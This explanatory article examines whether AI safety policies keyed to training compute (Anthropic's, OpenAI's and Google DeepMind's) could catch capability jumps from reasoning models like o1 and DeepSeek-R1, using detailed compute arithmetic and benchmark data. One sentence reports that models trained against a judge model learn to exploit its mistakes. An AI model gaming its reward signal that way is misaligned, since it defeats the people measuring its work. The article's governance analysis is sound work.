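# Reasoning models and inference scaling as a test of safety policies keyed to compute

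## What is a compute-keyed safety policy, and what changed with reasoning models?

A compute-keyed safety policy bases safety duties for AI models on the amount of computation used to build them. The policy can be a company's own commitment or a law. The amount of computation can determine when a company must test a model, or whether the policy covers that model at all. An early example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), committed the developer of the Claude models to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (explained below), and also every three months.

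For several years, language models improved largely because developers used more computation to train them, so compute-keyed safety policies could treat training computation as a rough measure of ability. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) introduced o1, the first "reasoning model", which works through a problem at length before it answers. Its large gains in mathematics and programming came from extra training of a new kind and from longer thinking at run time. It was no longer obvious that a company tracking training computation would foresee the next jump in ability.

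### Counting the arithmetic

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numerical values (often many billions of them) that determine its output, until it does well on a body of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a law and technology journal, likens the amount of compute to the distance a car has traveled. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, a standard AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations if it runs for a week.

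For a language model there is a shortcut that needs no knowledge of the chips. These models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the model multiplies a number by each parameter and adds the result to a running sum, so the cost is about two operations per parameter. Learning from that token takes a second pass, backwards through the network, to work out how each parameter should change, and this pass costs about twice as much as the first. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, added the two together and got six operations per parameter per token:

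training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses Chinchilla, a model from 2022, as a reference case. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, equivalent to about 3,100 A100 chips running at full speed for a week. The formula omits a few smaller costs, such as one that grows with the length of text the model processes at once, but these hardly matter when the differences of interest are factors of four or ten.

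### Why compute looked like a forecast

Most of this arithmetic traditionally went into pretraining, the first training stage, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large body of data. The "loss" measures how large its prediction errors are. Kaplan and colleagues trained models from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion and found that the loss followed a power law, meaning that each time compute grows by a given factor, the loss shrinks by a given proportion. Their exponent for compute used efficiently was about 0.05, so doubling the compute cuts the loss by a little over 3 percent, and multiplying it by ten cuts the loss by about 11 percent. These gains were small but steady, and some of the trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude.

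Researchers call such curves scaling laws. They hold only if the compute is used well. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the study behind Chinchilla, found that model size and training data should grow in about equal proportion, correcting earlier advice from Kaplan and colleagues to put most of any extra compute into a bigger model.

A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described using a scaling law to predict GPT-4's final loss. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the training run began, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and reported that it was accurate. It also forecast how often GPT-4 would pass a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. A developer that can make such predictions knows roughly how well a model will perform before training ends, which is necessary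 for an early-warning system. But the programming forecast left out the 15 hardest problems, and OpenAI conceded that some capabilities "remain hard to predict".

A less famous result in the same report probably matters more for safety policy. After pretraining, OpenAI trained GPT-4 with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to steer its behavior. On average, the model did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after this training. If later training changes how a model behaves but barely changes its abilities, then counting the operations in pretraining captures nearly everything that affects how dangerous the model is.

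Heim and Koessler made this case carefully. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. None of these correlations is tight, so they called compute "a very crude proxy" for risk, but they still thought it was the best early filter available. They recommended counting only pretraining compute, since fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of data) usually added about 1 percent to the total. They knew that techniques applied after pretraining could improve capability as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, and they wanted capability tests to detect those gains. They also allowed that pretraining might one day matter less. Writing earlier in the year that o1 was released, they did not expect an abrupt break between compute and risk.

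In fairness to them, a scaling law is a line fitted to past training runs, so it neither predicts such a break nor rules one out. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, describes a scaling law as a local empirical model whose slope can differ from one experimental regime to another.

### Answering at once and thinking at length

Suppose six friends want to split a restaurant bill. Two of them drank no wine, one paid a deposit in advance, and the tip is 20 percent. An ordinary chat model may immediately give six plausible figures that are each wrong by a few dollars. Before answering, a reasoning model writes a page or more of working. It lists who had what, adds up the shares, gets a total that doesn't match the bill, traces the error to a tip applied twice, and redoes that part.

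A reasoning model learns to work through long chains of thought during reasoning training, a stage of reinforcement learning after pretraining that rewards it for reaching correct answers this way. This makes the model more likely to use methods that lead to correct answers. OpenAI reported that o1 learned in this way to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones, and change its approach when the first one failed. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems, compared with 12 percent for GPT-4o, the company's earlier model.

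Writing the page of working takes compute every time. Inference compute is the computation used to run a finished model. The model is no longer learning, so only the two operations per parameter remain, and a model the size of Chinchilla needs about 140 billion operations per token. A 50-token reply to the friends takes 7 × 10^12 operations, and 5,000 tokens of working take a hundred times as many. The training compute is identical in the two cases because the same model has just run for longer.

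Developers can now use additional computation in two places besides pretraining, and OpenAI found that performance rose with more computation in both. It added that the constraints on scaling them "differ substantially" from those on pretraining. The philosopher Toby Ord described the consequence for policy in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). If capability can grow through inference after release, a model below a training-compute threshold may perform like one above it. Ord distinguished this case from inference inside the laboratory, where a developer runs a model at length to produce training material for the next one. This internal inference is part of making a model, but a count of training compute can still miss it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that such estimates typically cover only the final pretraining run.

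Longer thinking helps only on some tasks. Ord's rule of thumb is that it helps most on tasks that a person would also have to do slowly and methodically, and on those with a checkable answer, such as mathematics and programming. Training compute still matters as a measure of capability, although a model can improve without any increase in it. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compared benchmark scores across many models and found that those with more training compute did better at any given inference budget.

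### Effective compute

Developers knew in 2023 that a raw count of operations would miss improvements in training methods, and effective compute was the remedy. Effective compute is the training compute that a baseline method would need to match a model's performance. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, count one method as twice as good as another if it reaches the same result with half the compute. If a developer trains its next model with twice as many operations and a method that is twice as good, the old method would need 2 × 2 = 4 times the previous model's operations to match the new model, so effective compute has risen fourfold.

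Ho and colleagues used over 200 evaluations of language models between 2012 and 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a set level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. They measured improvements in pretraining and explicitly excluded techniques such as prompting a finished model to reason step by step.

In principle, one could include those techniques too by using the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement. Ruiloba Portilla cites a gain of ten for reasoning models on certain science and mathematics benchmarks. But the gain depends on which kind of performance is compared, since a model that has become much better at olympiad problems may be hardly better at predicting ordinary text. Even within pretraining, the gain depends on the size of the model. *On the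 Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that the same set of innovations saves different amounts of compute at different scales, and that at the scale of 2023 models a single change of network design accounts for 72 percent of the progress (on a logarithmic scale).

### When to test, when to act, and who is covered

Most developers' policies are based on what Holden Karnofsky called an if-then commitment in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). If a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer delays the model until they are. For example, if a model could talk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure that users cannot easily get that help from it.

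Developers use compute to decide when to test a model, because nobody knows what a model can do until someone tests it, and thorough testing is slow and expensive. A checkpoint is a preset point at which the developer has to test, such as Anthropic's threshold of a fourfold rise in effective compute.

A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a policy requires stronger safeguards. It too can be a number. Anthropic's 2023 policy set one at a 50 percent success rate on a list of tasks meant to show early signs that a model could copy itself and keep running without human help.

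Laws mostly use numbers for a third purpose, as scope thresholds that determine which models or developers a rule covers. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. Heim and Koessler supported using compute this way but argued against using it to determine which safeguards a model finally needs.

These numbers fail in different ways. A badly placed scope threshold exempts a risky model or burdens a harmless one, and outsiders can see either mistake fairly easily. A checkpoint that fails to trigger a test is harder to notice. Without the test, there is no result to compare with the capability threshold, however well chosen that threshold is.

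Judging how well the policies handled reasoning models therefore takes three questions, about foresight, measurement and timely testing. The first is whether the people who wrote a policy anticipated large gains without a matching rise in pretraining compute. Anthropic, at least, had considered the possibility, since it added the three-month interval to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. The second is whether the quantity they chose to track would have risen far enough to reach a checkpoint. The third is whether anyone tested the new models for dangerous capabilities before release, for whatever reason. The answers can differ, since a company could test every model on time because a product launch was due, even if the compute it tracked had not risen.

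## How were the first compute checkpoints meant to work?

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to test their AI models for severe risks. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published detailed policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, was called ARC Evals when it advised Anthropic on the oldest of these policies. All three companies planned their tests around rises in effective compute. Each also included some other reason to test, and these other reasons probably matter more for reasoning models than the compute figures.

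### Anthropic's fourfold step

Under its policy, which took effect on September 19, 2023, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle pathogens. It put Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2 and promised to look for early signs of level 3. A model reaches level 3 if it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it shows early signs that it could copy itself and keep running. If a test found warning signs before the matching security was in place, Anthropic would pause training.

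Nobody can test a model continuously, because training runs come in discrete sizes, a half-trained model is awkward to test, and a serious test may need its own fine-tuning. Anthropic therefore assumed that it might overshoot a dangerous level, and used the fourfold checkpoint to limit how far. The checkpoint applied even if a model reached it in the middle of a training run.

The mid-training condition covers large jumps in compute between models. If the next model will end up with 16 times the effective compute of the last one tested, Anthropic's rule requires a test at 4x as well as at the end, so the company learns something before training finishes. A half-trained model may do worse than it will after final fine-tuning, so Anthropic promised to fine-tune it before testing.

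The extra tests every three months covered Anthropic's own improvements to a model, but Anthropic also had to allow for improvements that others might make. A model would count as level 3 if it was dangerous as it stood, or if it would become dangerous after further post-training that cost less than 1 percent of the total training cost. Post-training here included fine-tuning, prompting, tool use and scaffolding, which is software that runs a model repeatedly, splits up its task and feeds results back to it. Anthropic had theft in mind. If a thief stole a model that cost $50 million to train and spent less than $500,000 improving it and removing its trained refusals, the resulting abilities would still count as the original model's.

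Anthropic also planned for the possibility that testers had not drawn out a model's full ability. If it became clear that a model already on sale could pass the tests for dangerous abilities, Anthropic would stop supplying new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. If a model turned out to have passed the next level during training, Anthropic would lock down its weights (the file of parameters) at once, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them.

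### The arithmetic of the buffer

Anthropic designed its tests to raise the alarm at a level of ability somewhat below the one it worried about. It wanted this gap, the safety buffer, to be worth a factor of six in effective compute. If the alarm goes off at an effective compute of A, the danger level lies at 6A. The worst case is a model that comes in just under A at one test, so that nothing happens. Training continues, and the next test falls due at 4A, where the alarm does go off:

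danger level ÷ level at the next test = 6A ÷ 4A = 1.5

Effective compute would have to rise by another 50 percent before the model became dangerous. Anthropic wanted this margin so that training could continue during testing. Most models would have a larger margin. A model at half the alarm level at the first test would be at twice the alarm level by the second, leaving a threefold margin. For higher safety levels, Anthropic thought it might test at every doubling of effective compute, which would leave a threefold margin even in the worst case.

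Setting a buffer of six is hard because the dangerous model doesn't exist yet, so nobody can check how much compute separates it from the present one. In practice, Anthropic lowered the pass marks. For self-copying, it listed five sample tasks that should each take an expert two to eight hours, such as adding a feature to open-source web software. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks was enough to trigger the alarm. A model with a 10 percent chance on each try would therefore pass a given task about 65 percent of the time (1 − 0.9^10). Anthropic reasoned that someone could probably raise such a model's success rate substantially with little effort.

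These marks are cautious, but the policy doesn't connect them to the number six. Anthropic wrote only that it had "aimed" for that figure. If the alarm went off and a closer look showed the real gap was larger, Anthropic would write new tests.

### What the arithmetic assumes

The calculation works only if dangerous ability rises smoothly with effective compute. If it does, a model that would need 1.5 times as much effective compute to become dangerous is only slightly weaker than a dangerous one, and a good test can show how close it is. Anthropic knew of at least one weakness in this assumption, noting that performance may not scale linearly with compute partway through a training run.

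Ability might jump between A and 4A, so that a model fails almost every task at one test and is dangerous by the next. More frequent tests would help with that. Ability might also rise while measured effective compute hardly changes, in which case the next compute checkpoint would never be reached, however small the step between checkpoints.

The buffer gives some protection even if a developer's measure of effective compute misses the gain from a new technique. (Anthropic suggested measuring a model's error in predicting text, or something like it.) Suppose a model came in just under the alarm line at its last test, and the developer has found a technique with a compute-equivalent gain of g. If the developer applies the technique the day after that test, the model stays below the danger level as long as g is less than 6. If it applies the technique just before the next compute checkpoint,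 when ordinary progress has already used up a factor of four, g must be less than 1.5.

Developers have to rely mainly on the three-month clause to detect a gain of this sort. At the pace that Ho and colleagues estimated, better methods halve the necessary compute every eight months, so a developer that never used more operations would need 16 months to raise its effective compute fourfold. The three-month clause would require five tests in that time. Developers were also using more operations, so they would reach compute checkpoints sooner, but a company that keeps improving a model it has already pretrained might not reach one for a long time. Even under the three-month clause, a new technique could go untested for up to three months, and Anthropic did not include product releases in its timing clause.

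### OpenAI's breakthrough clause

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on December 18, 2023. The framework covered four areas of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the model's ability to act on its own. OpenAI graded the risk in each from low to critical. It would release a model only if safeguards kept the risk in every area at medium or below, and would develop it further only if they kept the risk at high or below.

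OpenAI promised to test "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", including after any ">2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough". Its compute threshold was stricter than Anthropic's, which was a fourfold increase. The breakthrough clause was more unusual, because neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind named a change of method as a reason to test immediately regardless of compute. A new way of training models to reason would seem to count as such a breakthrough.

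Its weakness is that OpenAI defined neither "effective compute" nor "major breakthrough". Outsiders could try to estimate whether compute had doubled, but only OpenAI could decide whether an improvement was major enough to count. A series of modest improvements might never qualify, even if together they had the same effect as a breakthrough.

The clause was also easy to overlook. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes a passage from OpenAI's announcement that mentions tests "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs" but not breakthroughs. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, had a concern related to the smoothness problem. He thought the biggest danger in OpenAI's plan to learn from gradual releases was failing to see what was coming just when "something discontinuous happens".

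OpenAI relied on forecasts and gave no figure for a safety buffer. If it expected a model to reach high risk, stronger security had to be ready by the time the model got there. A dedicated team would report monthly to an advisory group, the company's leadership and the board, though the interval could change. Its tests would cover the "worst known case", using prompts and fine-tuning tailored to a particular misuse. Forecasts have an advantage over a fixed buffer because they can account for a new technique as soon as someone discovers it. But a forecast drawn from past trends depends on smooth progress at least as much as a buffer does.

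### Google DeepMind's sixfold step

Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework* on May 17, 2024, and announced it in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024). The framework centers on "Critical Capability Levels", the minimum abilities with which a model could cause severe harm if nobody took precautions. The company aimed to evaluate its models "every 6x in effective compute" and "for every 3 months of fine-tuning progress". By its rough estimate, a sixfold rise corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. That agrees with the Chinchilla study, because if parameters and training data grow equally, each grows by the square root of six, or about 2.45.

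Google DeepMind wanted its early-warning tests to flag a model before it came within a factor of six in effective compute, or within three months of fine-tuning, of a critical level. The worst case is less favorable than Anthropic's. A model just below the alarm threshold at one test could have six times as much effective compute by the next, which would put it at the critical level just as that test fell due. The real buffer may have been larger, since six was a minimum. But a model could gain almost six times the effective compute and almost three months of fine-tuning before either triggered a test, and a buffer sized for one or the other might not cover both.

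The time clause is also ambiguous, since "3 months of fine-tuning progress" could mean three calendar months or the amount of progress that three months of work would bring. *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*, a forum post, objected that the intervals were an "aim" and not a commitment. Google DeepMind didn't expect to have the framework in force until early 2025, some months after OpenAI released o1.

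| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in effective compute between tests | 4x, including mid-training | more than 2x | 6x (an aim) |
| Other reasons to test | every three months | a major algorithmic breakthrough, or any non-trivial change in capability | every three months of fine-tuning progress (an aim) |
| Safety buffer | 6x | no figure; forecasts | at least 6x, or three months of fine-tuning |
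| Least room left at the next compute checkpoint | 1.5x | no figure | none |
| Improvements that count as part of the model | post-training that costs under 1% of training | the best known prompts and fine-tuning for a given misuse | reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning and scaffolding |

### What the companies foresaw

All three companies allowed for capability gains that did not come from more compute, and OpenAI said so most plainly. In *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, an update for the UK AI Safety Summit in October 2023, OpenAI (2023) explained that it avoided the name "Responsible Scaling Policy" because a model's abilities can improve dramatically even when its scale hardly grows. It gave better algorithms as an example. This was eleven months before o1. After reasoning models arrived, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* similarly described advances in reasoning as improving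 models "sometimes without major new training runs".

One example scenario in OpenAI's beta framework involves such a gain. The testing team discovers a much more effective way of prompting models, redoes its estimates, and finds that the risk of cyberattacks will probably become critical within six months, when a new model finishes training. "Critical" means, for instance, that a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in any software without human help. The team asks for an urgent decision. The advisory group and the chief executive agree that work on the model must stop until safeguards can bring the risk down to high, and they tighten security.

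In OpenAI's scenario, a technique that needs no training leads the company to change its plans without waiting for a compute checkpoint. This shows foresight, but the technique only changes the forecast and does not immediately make the existing model critical. The danger arrives with the next large training run, which leaves six months to prepare. OpenAI did not work through a case in which the new method makes a model dangerous without a bigger model on the way.

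Anthropic's policy suggests the same view, though less explicitly. Anthropic defined "scaling" to include better algorithms as well as more compute. It expected that more dangerous models might need a larger buffer because post-training techniques were developing quickly. It also admitted, when discussing stolen models, that the size of future improvements was hard to estimate.

### Two estimates from 2023

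Researchers were already trying to make that estimate. *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, came out in July 2023, before any of the three policies. It examined five techniques that let a developer use more compute in training and less in inference, or the reverse. One was to generate many answers and filter out the bad ones, and another was to have the model reason step by step.

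Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb, which Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* repeats, was that each technique can save about a factor of ten in either training or inference compute, in exchange for somewhat more than a factor of ten in the other. A developer could combine techniques to save a factor of 100 or perhaps 1,000, but the techniques partly overlap, so their savings don't fully multiply. The exchange is far better where a computer can easily check answers, as with a program that has to pass automatic tests or a formal mathematical proof. In those cases, a million times more inference compute could replace a thousand times more training compute. Villalobos and Atkinson doubted that many economically important tasks were like this.

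They also saw the implications for policy. A company that serves millions of users has a strong incentive to keep inference cheap, so it will tend to sell a version that is economical to run. They suggested that GPT-4, run at greater expense, could perform on some tasks like a model larger than any that existed at the time.

Data from reasoning models fit the rule reasonably well. Ruiloba Portilla compared models on a set of hard science questions and found that one trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed about 14 times as many tokens (1.6 million versus 111,300) to match one trained with ten times as much compute. In an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord estimates that ten times more inference compute usually helps as much as roughly three to ten times more pretraining.

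The other study appeared in the same month as OpenAI's framework. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed techniques that improve a model after its initial training and, where the data allowed, calculated a compute-equivalent gain for each. They searched published results for cases in which a small model with the technique beat a larger model without it, and ran no experiments of their own. The ratio of the two models' training compute gives a lower bound on the gain.

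On some mathematics tests, a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM did better when prompted to reason step by step than the 540-billion-parameter version did when it answered directly. Both were trained on the same amount of text, so the prompting had about the same effect as a ninefold increase in training compute, for up to ten times the inference compute. In another experiment, a 6-billion-parameter model generated 100 solutions to each word problem, and a second model selected the most promising one. This beat a 175-billion-parameter model, a gain equivalent to more than 26 times the training compute. With an elaborate scaffold that used about 80 times the inference compute, GPT-3.5 outscored GPT-4 on a programming test.

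In the survey's experiment most similar to reasoning training, models wrote programming puzzles and proposed solutions. A computer ran the solutions, and the models trained further on the ones that worked. This used about 0.04 percent of the original training compute and produced a gain of more than 22, although the comparison models had no special training in programming.

Davidson and colleagues found gains above 5 for most techniques and above 20 for some. Epoch AI's summary of the study gives a typical range of 5 to 30. Fine-tuning usually took less than 1 percent of the compute used in the original training, while inference in some cases took about 100 times as much compute as before. Nearly all the techniques would have fit within Anthropic's 1 percent allowance. The main exceptions were teaching a small model to imitate a larger one, at about 2.5 percent, and fine-tuning on a large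 body of carefully cleaned scientific text, at about 10 percent.

A sixfold buffer looks small next to these figures. A new technique with a fivefold gain, applied to a model just under the alarm line, would immediately use up most of it. If the model had already moved some way toward its next checkpoint, the technique could carry it past the danger level. Davidson and colleagues recommended a safety buffer and cited Anthropic's as an example, but they also wanted developers to test with the best techniques available and treat the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities.

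The gains are an imprecise guide for several reasons. Testers who use the best known techniques have already counted those gains, so only gains from new techniques reduce the buffer. Researchers also tend to publish comparisons that favor their methods. The larger PaLM model was trained on too little text for its size, which exaggerates the benefit of step-by-step prompting, and newer models gained less from it. Most of the techniques help only with certain tasks. Training GPT-3 to follow instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900-fold on that skill but none on many other language tests. The ratio has no meaning for a task that a bare model cannot do at any size, such as operating laboratory equipment, and some dangerous tasks are probably like this.

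Neither the survey nor Anthropic's allowance fits reasoning training perfectly, because both focus on additions to a finished model that take little compute. A developer can also use a large amount of its own compute for reinforcement learning after pretraining. If that stage uses more than 1 percent of the total, Anthropic's testers did not have to allow for it when they assessed the model beforehand. They would find the new ability at the next test, which could be up to three months later if measured effective compute had not risen fourfold.

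## How large were the gains, and how much compute did they take?

Nine months after Davidson and colleagues surveyed ways to improve a finished model that take little compute, OpenAI announced o1. It published test scores showing how large the improvement was, but not how much compute it took. Most of what outsiders know about the compute comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that built a similar model four months later and described the process in detail.

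### The jump from GPT-4o to o1

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o mainly on mathematics, programming and science. AIME, the olympiad qualifying exam, has 15 problems with numerical answers. Codeforces runs programming contests and rates contestants much as chess federations rate players. GPQA Diamond asks multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that are hard even for people with doctorates. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. At first OpenAI released only an early version of o1, called o1-preview.

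| One attempt per question | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| Codeforces rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| MMLU | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |

(OpenAI's text gives GPT-4o 12 percent on AIME, where its table has 9.3. The difference hardly matters next to 74.)

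The gains from GPT-4o to o1 varied widely by task. On Codeforces, the score rose from the 11th percentile of human contestants to the 89th. On MMLU it rose by less than three points, although GPT-4o's score was already high. On GPQA, the physics score rose from about 60 to 93 percent, but the biology score rose only from 62 to 69. When people compared answers without knowing which model wrote them, they strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for programming, data analysis and mathematics, but not for some writing tasks.

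The table compares o1, which OpenAI ran at its longest thinking setting, with a model that answers almost immediately. Running o1 repeatedly raised its scores further. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each AIME problem gave 83 percent, and picking from 1,000 answers with a trained scoring function gave 93 percent. OpenAI also trained a version of o1 further on programming and tested it on the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. With the 50 submissions per problem that human contestants get, it scored 213 points, about the middle of the field. With 10,000 submissions it scored 362, which would have won a gold medal.

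Later models have surpassed these scores. OpenAI's next major reasoning model, o3, reached about 88 percent on a version of AIME by April 2025, and leading models in 2026 have little room to improve on any of the tests in the table.

### Two curves with no numbers on the axis

OpenAI also published two graphs of o1's accuracy on AIME, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against the compute used to answer each question. The compute axes were logarithmic and the points on each graph fell close to a straight line, so each tenfold increase in compute added about the same number of percentage points. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes.

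In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord measured the unlabelled graphs and found that each covers about a hundredfold range of compute, which a later version with labels confirmed. Over that range, more thinking at run time raised o1's score from about 20 to 80 percent, while more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33 to 66 percent. The reinforcement learning line is roughly half as steep, so the same improvement needs about twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Ord concluded that 10,000 times more compute for reinforcement learning improves the score as much as 100 times more compute for thinking.

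Ord's estimate is rough. At 33 points per hundredfold increase, a 60-point gain would take about 4,000 times more reinforcement learning. But a longer curve in OpenAI's launch video for o3 fits his estimate better, with accuracy rising from about 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase. Either way, reinforcement learning gives poor returns per operation. It was attractive in 2024 because developers had been using so little that they could multiply the amount many times with little additional compute.

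### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek first used reinforcement learning alone to train an experimental model, R1-Zero. It gave R1-Zero problems with checkable answers and an instruction to write out the reasoning before the answer, but no examples of good reasoning to copy.

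At each training step, the model received 32 problems and wrote 16 attempts at each. A program scored every attempt by fixed rules. A mathematics answer earned a reward if it matched the known solution, and a piece of code earned one if it passed a set of tests. Following the required layout earned a reward too. The model then learned from how the 16 attempts at a problem compared with one another:

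advantage of an attempt = (its reward − average reward of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Ignoring layout, suppose that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and that 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The training step makes the text of right attempts more likely and that of wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem, so the problems have to be hard but solvable for the model. DeepSeek also limited how far the model could change in one step and how far it could drift from a recent copy of itself.

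DeepSeek avoided using a second model to judge the reasoning, because in long training runs the model being trained tends to learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. This choice restricts the method to subjects where a simple program can check the answer.

In 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, or to 86.7 percent with a majority vote over several attempts. On the hardest of the five difficulty levels in MATH, its accuracy rose from about 55 to 90 percent. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although no reward depended on length. As the model learned to go back over its work, words such as "mistake", "check" and "wait" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and became common only after step 8,000. DeepSeek attributes this to the model discovering new strategies, but DeepSeek also doubled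 the maximum answer length at step 8,200, and accuracy and length both jumped then.

Memorization cannot explain much of R1-Zero's AIME result, because the model also scored 88 percent on a Chinese mathematics olympiad held after its base model's training text ended in July 2024. R1-Zero may still have memorized some AIME answers, since that year's exam took place months before the cutoff and DeepSeek admits that its filter could not catch paraphrased problems.

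R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and did poorly at general writing. To make R1, the model it released, DeepSeek added fine-tuning on example answers and a further round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. R1 was much better at following instructions, but its AIME score was only about two points higher, at 79.8 percent.

R1 improved on V3, the ordinary chat model DeepSeek had built on the same base, mostly in areas where DeepSeek had trained it to improve. R1 scored 66 percent to V3's 36 on a test of competitive programming and 72 to 59 on GPQA Diamond. It gained only two points on MMLU and lost three on a test of following precise formatting instructions. DeepSeek also saw no large improvement in software engineering, where it had done little reinforcement learning because solutions take so long to check.

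### What R1 cost

DeepSeek put the whole reasoning stage at 147,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips, including 101,000 for R1-Zero. The total would cost $294,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. For V3, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.788 million hours and $5.576 million. Reasoning training added about 5 percent to V3's chip hours. That is more than the 1 percent that Anthropic's testers had to allow for under the 2023 policy, but small for such a large change in ability. Neither the reasoning total nor the V3 total includes preparatory experiments.

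The share is probably smaller still in operations. DeepSeek's settings imply about 5.3 million attempts in R1-Zero's training (10,400 steps × 32 problems × 16 attempts). If every attempt had run to the maximum length, the model would have written about 2.1 × 10^11 tokens. Writing a token takes two operations per active parameter, and learning from it takes six more:

8 × 3.7 × 10^10 parameters × 2.1 × 10^11 tokens ≈ 6 × 10^22 FLOP

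By the same method, pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the reinforcement learning took about 2 percent as much. This shortcut leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the text, which matters for very long answers, but most attempts were far shorter than the maximum. Chips usually do less arithmetic per hour when generating text than when pretraining a model, which would explain why reinforcement learning's share of chip time is higher than its share of FLOP.

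Before DeepSeek published its costs, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* (2025) relied on Ege Erdil's estimate that R1's reinforcement learning had cost about $1 million and used 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 20 percent of the compute for pretraining. That estimate was several times too high, even though it was careful and DeepSeek was the most open developer. Estimates for OpenAI's models could easily be as far off.

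### A tenfold gain, on some tests

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the compute-equivalent gain for several models, which is how many times more pretraining compute would have been needed for the same improvement. They plotted the scores of OpenAI's GPT models on a test against training compute and fitted an S-shaped curve. They then read off the compute at which the curve matched o1's score and divided it by the compute used to train GPT-4o, o1's likely starting point. On GPQA Diamond, the gain was about ninefold.

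Ho and Berg repeated the exercise on MATH and a mock version of AIME, and with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the pair of models. The estimated gains ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. They thought the reasoning models had probably used less than 20 percent more training compute than the models they were built from. A tenfold gain is larger than any of the steps in the companies' early policies, though a developer's own measure of effective compute might not show it.

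The estimate has several weaknesses, and Ho and Berg called parts of their method "quite suspicious". Only a few models were available for each curve. The curves ignore improvements in pretraining methods, so they probably understate the gain from reasoning. The pairing of models is partly guesswork, since Anthropic never said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. The gain also depends on how long the reasoning model is allowed to think, so a model has no single gain. A very large gain may not correspond to a model that could be built, because there might not be enough text in the world to pretrain it.

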